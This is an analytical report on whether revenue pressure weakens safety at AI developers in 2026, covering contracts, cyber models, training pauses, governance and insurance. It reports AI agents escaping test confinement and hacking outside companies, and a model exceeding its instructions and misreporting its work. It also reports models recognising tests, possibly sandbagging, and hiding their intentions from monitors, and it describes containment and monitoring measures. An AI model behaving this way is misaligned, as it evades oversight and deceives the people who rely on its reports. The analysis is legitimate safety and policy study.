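In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has feelings for the user. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the company could give adults the same protection but doesn't because engagement is profitable. That is Elgan's interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and some adults would object to the limits. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that the teenage version failed in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). From the end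 of 2026, the European Union will require OpenAI to identify and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental health (Mint, *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*).

### Military work

OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as defending software, was worthwhile. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It had made the promise after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage. When it dropped the promise, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

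OpenAI and Google each won a Pentagon contract in mid-2025 worth up to $200 million, equal to about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and about 0.05% of Google's. Defence may become a much larger market, but these contracts were too small to make up a shortfall at OpenAI, and Google was not in financial difficulty. The link between a revenue shortfall and the companies' rule changes is therefore weak for OpenAI and close to absent for Google.

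Tom's Guide reports that in early 2026, while Anthropic was disputing limits of this kind with the Pentagon, OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight procedures. Much of the work is administration, logistics and cybersecurity. The serious risks are that a model's mistake gets people killed, or that a government uses AI to watch its own citizens. If armed forces relied on such models in decisions about nuclear weapons or large numbers of autonomous weapons, the result could be catastrophic.

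### Selling models that can hack

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026, carries the clearest catastrophic risk of any product discussed here. According to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI rates it Critical, a level reserved for models that can develop working attacks on previously unknown software flaws without human help. OpenAI's researchers used it to develop attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, the software at the core of many servers. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, according to figures in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In a test by the industrial security company Dragos, the model found two unknown flaws in software that manages a mock power plant's protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong.

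OpenAI trains its cyber models to refuse fewer requests because security staff need them to attack their own systems before criminals do. It relies instead on controlling who can use the models. OpenAI released its first cyber model of the year in April, verifying customers' identities and warning that it might restrict use where it could not see what they were doing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers approved for simulated attacks. By default, these customers can connect only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI also monitors them and blocks high-risk activity, especially against power and water systems.

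OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack a computer outside its assigned task, as some OpenAI agents had done when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The model avoided doing so in 99.93% of trials, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. An OpenAI official acknowledged that the model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The test also did not cover deliberate misuse by a customer or by a thief who steals a customer's password.

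OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), and it was preparing more cyber models when it missed its revenue target. But the autumn shortfall cannot have led OpenAI to create GPT-6 Cyber. The company had released three cyber models by August, and *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported its plans for GPT-6 Cyber in September, before sales stalled.

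A revenue shortfall could still affect how quickly OpenAI gives more customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI planned to extend the model within weeks to everyone approved for simulated attacks. Each new customer brings in revenue, but also adds employees who could misuse the model and accounts that someone could steal. Wider access also has a safety argument, since some defenders complain that OpenAI's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion in credits to defenders, including those with little money, which supports its claim that the programme is not only about sales. Google, which has plenty of cash, has begun giving vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions, so OpenAI would risk losing customers if it widened access more slowly.

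## When have AI developers given up revenue for safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned down sales or delayed models for safety reasons in 2026, even though OpenAI was burning billions of dollars a month. We would expect the opposite if financial pressure led developers to compromise on safety. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and several followed security failures that the companies had to fix anyway. OpenAI's sales were also growing fast when it made the most expensive of its decisions.

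The companies have published very little about what these decisions cost them, so the costs in the table are rough judgements.

| 2026 | Decision | Likely cost | Company's reason | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | a contract worth up to $200 million, and perhaps billions in other sales | it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | keeping the loyalty of staff and customers |
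| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations | some sales of its best model | attackers could use it to find software flaws | too few machines to serve everyone; publicity |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | later launches | its agents had hacked another company, and its next model might be dangerous | urgent security repairs; fear of lawsuits |
| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | later launches | better security and alignment | its own models had broken into outside organisations |
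| September | OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | some sales to security teams, plus the cost of monitoring | criminals could misuse them | legal exposure |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | later launches | a model had got onto the internet during training | urgent security repairs; political scrutiny |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | two to seven weeks of sales | it overstepped its instructions and misreported its work | customers dislike unreliable products |
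| By the end of November | Anthropic delays the first stage of training new models by six weeks | later launches | unrelated to any safety incident, it says | scarce computing capacity |

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts military contractors from using a company's products. Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed.

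The contract was worth about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. The label put far more money at risk, and Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Instead, revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. The publicity may have helped, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store within days.

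When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could not have known that doing so would cost it little money. The refusal is the best example in the table of a developer risking a large loss for a principle, because no accident or regulator forced Anthropic to refuse and the government punished it for doing so. But Anthropic had raised $30 billion that same month, so the refusal is weak evidence of how a developer short of cash would act. OpenAI, which was losing much more money, accepted the terms. That fits the pressure pathway, though the contract was too small to matter much to OpenAI's finances.

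### Models that only approved customers could use

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes. The aim was to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic gave up whatever other customers would have paid. But it was short of computing capacity and may not have been able to serve many more customers, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity.

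OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Other customers got a version that refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

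These limits probably lost OpenAI fewer customers than they would have if it had acted alone. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that Anthropic and Google also reserve their best hacking models for vetted customers, so a security team that OpenAI turned away could not easily buy an equivalent elsewhere. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but it did so because the US government asked it to. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI left users of its free and cheapest plans out of that launch. This probably saved OpenAI more in computing costs than it lost in sales.

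Monitoring may be the larger sacrifice because it is a continuing cost. OpenAI runs software that watches a model's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it does something unauthorised. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that monitoring its research took about 20% as much computing as the work being watched. It then extended monitoring to customers whose tasks let Astra use tools such as a web browser, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI. If the same rate had applied to the whole $7.5 billion that OpenAI spent on serving customers and other costs of revenue in 2025, monitoring would have cost

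20% × $7.5 billion = $1.5 billion

a year. This shows only the rough scale, since the rate varies a lot between tasks and OpenAI does not monitor every model this way. It is still a better test of the pressure pathway than a short pause. A developer that needed money could quietly monitor less, and its customers would probably notice only that the product had become faster.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

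In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the hacking abilities of Astra, which it was still developing, met its Critical rating. It stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

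OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that it was moving safety work onto the more secure systems first.

The pause did not reduce sales of existing models, so its cost depended on how far it delayed the next one. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra added $10 billion a year to revenue (an invented figure) and came out two weeks late. OpenAI would have lost

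$10 billion × 2/52 ≈ $0.4 billion,

or less than 1% of its cash burn for the year. That is a lot of money to give up, but not enough to change how long OpenAI could survive.

On 20 September, another model exploited a badly configured system to reach a public chatbot during training that should have been offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Rules OpenAI had published in August required staff to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Either this alert did not get top priority or the rule failed. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, along with internal uses that gave them access to tools.

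OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for these pauses. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and carrying on would have risked lawsuits, a government order and the loss of business customers who have to trust it with their own systems. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October, incidents involving American government websites had led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports. Still, OpenAI stopped before anyone ordered it to, and it could have repaired its systems while training continued. The pauses show that it would accept a delay of weeks after a recent, public failure, but not that it would do so to prevent a danger nobody had seen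 yet.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan on 28 September. The model was less lazy than its predecessors, but it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off in which training a model to keep going when a task gets difficult also makes it more likely to exceed its instructions.

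This was a more convincing sacrifice than the pauses, because GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had escaped in September and OpenAI already had a finished product that was better in some ways than the one it was selling. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since businesses will not pay much for an assistant that misreports its own work. For this kind of fault, safety and commercial interest favor the same decision, as Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation would suggest.

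OpenAI also had other new models to offer while it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and in October it gave all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6, according to GeekWeek's Polish report *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. The replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra arrived on 17 November, so OpenAI went without the improved model for between two and seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have released the original.

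### What OpenAI did when its growth stalled

OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or November 2026. Its investors had grown more worried about its finances, and it had reduced the size of its funding round and the valuation it was asking for, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. October to December is the best period so far for checking whether a revenue shortfall makes a developer careless.

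OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but cut off its most advanced models from the live internet during training and gave them a stored copy of the web to practise on instead. Before restarting, it had teams of its own hacking agents look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped from some of the containment software, but they found no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has since reserved computing for continuous tests of this kind and considers the results when deciding whether training can proceed, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026).

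Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting training off from the internet would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. He argued that full separation would mean moving research teams into the data centres, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI found a cheaper method. Anthropic had also begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, so OpenAI was not acting alone. The safeguard was incomplete, and in October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI has not explained what improvements would justify restoring access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet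 access for frontier model training*, so the company remains free to decide for itself.

The release of GPT-6.2 is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI advertised that the models produced better documents and cleaner code, and charged 20% less for Astra than for its predecessor, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Unlike some 2025 releases, GPT-6.2 came with a detailed system card. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the models' hacking abilities, and others had tested their knowledge of biological weapons.

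The system card contains some bad news, which thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sets out at length:

- Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- They were easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse, which partly fixed the problem.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from software that reads its reasoning.
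- It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that reached its High level for helping to improve AI itself.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its work. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related way. The fault may have been milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, and on most other alignment tests GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to sell. But the results thezvi quotes compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the withheld model, so they cannot rule out that OpenAI lowered its standard. Outside testing also raised a concern about biological threats. OpenAI found little progress in GPT-6.2's knowledge of them, but Sequitur Research found a large improvement. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them as a result, deliberately or not.

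Other decisions by OpenAI put caution ahead of sales. At launch, it planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to the smaller group of customers approved for simulated attacks, a tighter limit than before. The version for everyday chat, released to paying users on 23 November, refused slightly more legitimate requests, according to GeekWeek.

OpenAI is not known to have relaxed its formal safety commitments during these months. It loosened its advertising practices and plans to sell more cybersecurity models, but it was doing both before growth stalled.

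### Why two months at one company prove little

OpenAI may not have felt much pressure for most of the period. The Wall Street Journal blames the stall largely on the cool reception of GPT-6.2, which came out on 17 November, after OpenAI had finished testing it. The disappointment therefore cannot have affected those tests. It could affect later decisions, such as how quickly to release the next model, but most of those fall in 2027. OpenAI also had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it did not need to cut safety work to pay its bills.

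The reason for the shortfall also matters. As in Charles and colleagues' model of mines, delay costs less when demand is weak, and OpenAI's customers had lost some of their enthusiasm. OpenAI's caution may also have caused part of the shortfall, if the pauses and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra left it with weaker products in the autumn. In that case, a simple comparison of the shortfall and the caution would get cause and effect the wrong way round.

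OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents, which could have hidden the effect of weak sales. Anthropic offers a rough comparison, since it faced similar scrutiny while its sales were growing. It restricted internet access during training at about the same time and delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks. Both companies became more careful despite having very different finances, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than money. But Anthropic says that no safety incident prompted its delay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic may also have had other uses for the computing power, since customers wanted more than its machines could supply.

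Even without these complications, two months is too short. Suppose a developer normally weakens an important safety rule about once a year, and twice a year under financial pressure. If these changes come at random, the chance of seeing none in two months is

e^(−1/6) ≈ 85% without pressure, and e^(−2/6) ≈ 72% with it.

A clean record is only weak evidence that financial pressure has no effect. Less visible cuts, such as giving testers less computing power or fewer staff, might not show up in it.

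### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI developers to pace their progress, let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and coordinate with each other and eventually across countries. Competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition between them, so he argued that the American government would have to grant an exemption. Altman replied two days later that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting to earn trust, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He said that progress should be slower than it could be and that competition between American companies should not justify recklessness. He also admitted that the industry's safety frameworks had focused on finished models, when much of the danger now arises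 during training.

Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI said it would do the same. But thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that any broader slowdown has to include the whole industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes a plan to use AI to build better AI, and warns that it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. A company that believes this might accept a six-week delay but would find a six-month one very hard to justify to its shareholders.

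OpenAI made much the same argument on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that September's pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. They proposed that all developers be required to show that their safeguards are good enough before exceeding agreed levels of capability. Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. They would also suit a company that had fallen behind its rivals and wanted them to slow down too, so the proposal alone is not evidence of sacrifice.

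Others rejected a slowdown altogether. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and Trump called such fears a hoax, according to CBS News. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers built more slowly.

Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to check on each other. OpenAI suggests measuring models partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has published its own results. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare across companies and miss some improvements, such as those from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its scores from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

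## What can keep investors' pressure away from safety decisions?

Ordinary investors cannot vote out the people who run Anthropic, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. So neither company has to cut safety work just because shareholders want faster growth. But both have to pay for computing, and OpenAI still needs investors' money to do it. A safety protection can survive a shortage of cash only if managers cannot drop it to save money or time, and few existing protections meet that condition.

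### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. The status gives directors a defence if investors complain about a delayed launch, but the public can't use it to demand a delay.

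Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but it could replace directors who refused to dismiss him.

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, so any four can outvote all the public shareholders combined on those matters. Google and Amazon hold shares that generally carry no vote.

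The founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with employees, who have votes on certain special matters, according to thezvi. He also thinks the Trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the Trust controls the board, stock-exchange rules don't require Anthropic's committee for nominating directors to be independent, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it.

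These arrangements protect Anthropic's managers from investors, but they do much less to protect the public from those managers. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they have less reason than most executives to chase a higher share price. But they believe Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to do useful safety work. If that belief led them to rush a model, shareholders could not stop them, and the Trust might not be able to.

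### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurt shareholders in the near term. It added that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Such warnings are useful because an investor who bought shares after reading them would struggle to argue in court that Anthropic had hidden the financial risk of caution.

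Safety may also become more expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models increasingly carry out its safety research, and that the company fears a misaligned model could undermine this work. Anthropic also said it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. If so, the company would have to spend more to stay as confident in its models as it is now.

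The greater financial pressure comes from computing contracts. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft more than $250 billion over several years "regardless of actual usage", but much of its own revenue depends on how much customers use its models. At October's run rate, a one-fifth fall in usage would reduce revenue by

20% × $81 billion ≈ $16 billion a year,

while the machines it had reserved would cost the same as before. Anthropic could save something by giving up capacity it rents at short notice, but most of the lost revenue would come out of its profits. Founders and trustees can ignore a shareholder who wants more sales. They cannot vote away a bill from a supplier.

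### OpenAI's foundation and the people who fund the company

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which then owned about 26% of it, appoints the directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own safety framework would allow the release. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

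On paper, this is a stronger protection than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's directors may balance safety against profit. But most of the Foundation directors who would have to overrule the business also sit on its board.

OpenAI's history also shows that a board's legal control can be of little use, because the board cannot run the company without staff and money. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had the right to fire Altman and no duty to increase profits, dismissed him because it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable equity campaigned for his return, and he was back in five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

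A safety committee that blocked an important model could face the same opposition. Investors would have the most influence, and the Foundation's control would likely be weakest, when OpenAI most needed money, as it did in December 2026 while trying to close its $20 billion funding round. Anthropic's founders could more easily resist such a campaign at present because they have enough money to go years without new investors.

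### Does a stock-market listing make companies less safe?

Analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's quarterly earnings, and its share price can fall sharply if it misses one. eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed a forecast by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Anthropic now faces such forecasts too.

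Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether more workers are injured when companies are trying to hit an earnings forecast. They matched government injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the results of 868 listed companies, then compared companies that met a forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the rest, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12%.

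Among companies that barely met forecasts, injuries were more common where employees produced more and where managers cut discretionary spending. Caskey and Ozel could not observe safety spending directly because companies do not report it separately. The companies that barely met their forecasts were also not a random group, so they may have differed in other ways. But companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries, which is hard to explain if a lack of money was the main problem.

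The link between investors' pressure and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that relied on government contracts. In each case, someone outside management made injuries more expensive or harder to ignore. Few outsiders have that influence over AI developers' safety decisions, although business customers who ask about safety before they buy may have a similar effect.

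If listing adds pressure, leaving the stock market should relieve it. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020; journal version 2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw studied listed American companies that private equity firms bought outright between 1997 and 2007. Such buyouts usually involve a lot of borrowed money. The study compared 13,452 workplaces at 244 companies with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so underreporting probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

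The result is surprising because buyouts usually add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had linked to more injuries. Injuries did fall less where the new owners had borrowed more, so debt may still have done some harm that other changes outweighed. One of those changes may have been that companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, since injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders traded often. Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Executives they interviewed also described closer monitoring throughout the company, and owners who planned to sell the business again had a reason to improve its safety record. Changes to the board, such as a new chair or extra directors, did not predict safer workplaces.

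In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied the opposite change, when a listed company bought an American coal mine or the mine's owner went public. They compared each mine before and after the change.

- Output per hour of mining rose by 13%.
- Safety violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while there was no sign of more violations of the most dangerous kind.
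- Deaths rose by about four times the sample's average rate.

This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and deaths are rare enough that the last estimate must be uncertain. But it bears more directly on the main worry about AI than the injury studies do, because the listed companies seem to have accepted more small risks of a serious accident. The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers of listed companies feel more pressure to raise output when prices fall. In Charles and colleagues' metal mines, by contrast, higher prices led to more injuries. Being publicly listed may therefore extend the pressure to produce into years when prices are falling.

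*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018), another working paper, suggests that a shortage of cash and pressure from analysts reinforce each other. Injuries rose by about 6% in the year after an American state raised its corporate tax, and the effect was strongest at companies that barely met their forecasts. Tax cuts brought no matching fall in injuries, so companies seem to have cut safety when they lost money without restoring it when they gained some. Cohn and Wardlaw, by contrast, found that the 2004 tax holiday reduced injuries.

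Most of the companies in these studies had no founders with a guaranteed majority of votes. Anthropic's managers can survive a bad quarter more easily, so a listing should affect them less, though a falling share price would still hurt employees paid in shares. OpenAI would be more exposed if it listed while its losses were large.

### Which developers could pay $20 billion?

Shavell showed that the threat of lawsuits puts less pressure on a company that could not pay for the harm it might cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers would be unable to pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Several of his answers would be different now because the developers' finances have changed.

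| Developer | Trout's view in 2025 | Resources in 2026 | $20 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | could pay | $132 billion annual profit | 15% |
| Anthropic | probably could not, unless investors helped | more than $230 billion in hand | under 9% |
| OpenAI | uncertain | more than $130 billion on its balance sheet | about 15% |
| xAI | more likely than other start-ups to be able to pay | part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June | 27% of that sum |

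All four could now pay. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, whose revenue was at most about $100 million a year in 2025, may still be unable to. OpenAI's position would also get worse if it raised no more money and continued to burn $45 billion a year. Its money would fall below $20 billion after about

($130 billion − $20 billion) ÷ $45 billion a year ≈ 2.4 years,

or in early 2029. It might be unable to pay sooner, because suppliers would have claims too.

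The $20 billion threshold reflects what insurers can cover, not how much damage an AI catastrophe could do. Even Anthropic could not pay for a $500 billion disaster with the money it has. But Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. He doesn't think Altman or Musk would behave much differently if each company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. In his view, the bigger problems are the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from safety research they did not pay for. If he is right, extra money alone would do little to make developers more careful, as their conduct in 2025 also suggested.

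### The case for compulsory insurance

If inability to pay is not the main problem, insurance has to do more than cover damages. It can also make a developer pay for risk now. A company racing to launch may ignore a lawsuit that might come in five years, but it has to pay this year's premium, and an insurer can charge more if the company does poorly in testing.

Developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. According to Trout, their existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He therefore favours a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay inside the company. Trout works for a company that underwrites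 AI risks and could profit from such a law, although it did not fund his research.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes nuclear power as its model. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and a pool of insurers sends specialised engineers to inspect their plants. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which operators must join to get some kinds of cover. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Few outsiders have that much influence over an AI developer.

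Insurers don't always make their customers safer. A company with cover has less to lose from an accident, and insurers competing for business may charge too little or accept paperwork in place of real precautions. Trout's proposal for a single insurer would remove the competition, but the insurer would still have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. It would also have to be willing to charge a lot. At the 2% to 3% of cover that he assumes for American property and casualty insurance in general, $20 billion of cover would cost

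$20 billion × 2% to 3% = $400 million to $600 million a year.

This is around 1% of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, launching it seven weeks early would earn more than the whole premium, so a discount for good testing would change few launch dates. Requiring developers to have insurance before they can sell their models would matter more, because the insurer could then refuse to renew the policy until the company had finished its tests.

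Insurance also covers far less than the worst possible losses. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Trout proposes capping developers' liability, at a level he thinks need not be far above $200 billion, and having the government cover larger losses. Developers would then have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap, unless the government charged them for that cover too.

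### When customers pay for safety

A developer may invest in safety without any law if unsafe models cost its customers money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. One of his examples is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses some of its reputation, so it would pay more for a safer model. Its cost of producing each unit of its service is

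c = a + b/n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much accidents can cost the business, n is the amount of data used for safety training, and β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents.

The developer trains the model first and negotiates fees with each business afterwards. Suppose spending $10 million on safety would save its customers $15 million. If the developer has enough bargaining power to keep only 60% of that saving, its fees would rise by $9 million, so it does not invest, even though the two sides together would gain $5 million. A travel agency that makes its own chatbot safer, however, also takes customers from its rivals, so competing businesses tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

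The model can also show how fines and subsidies differ, if we simplify it by holding sales fixed and letting only the developer invest. The developer then chooses

n = (sβB/k)^(1/(1+β)),

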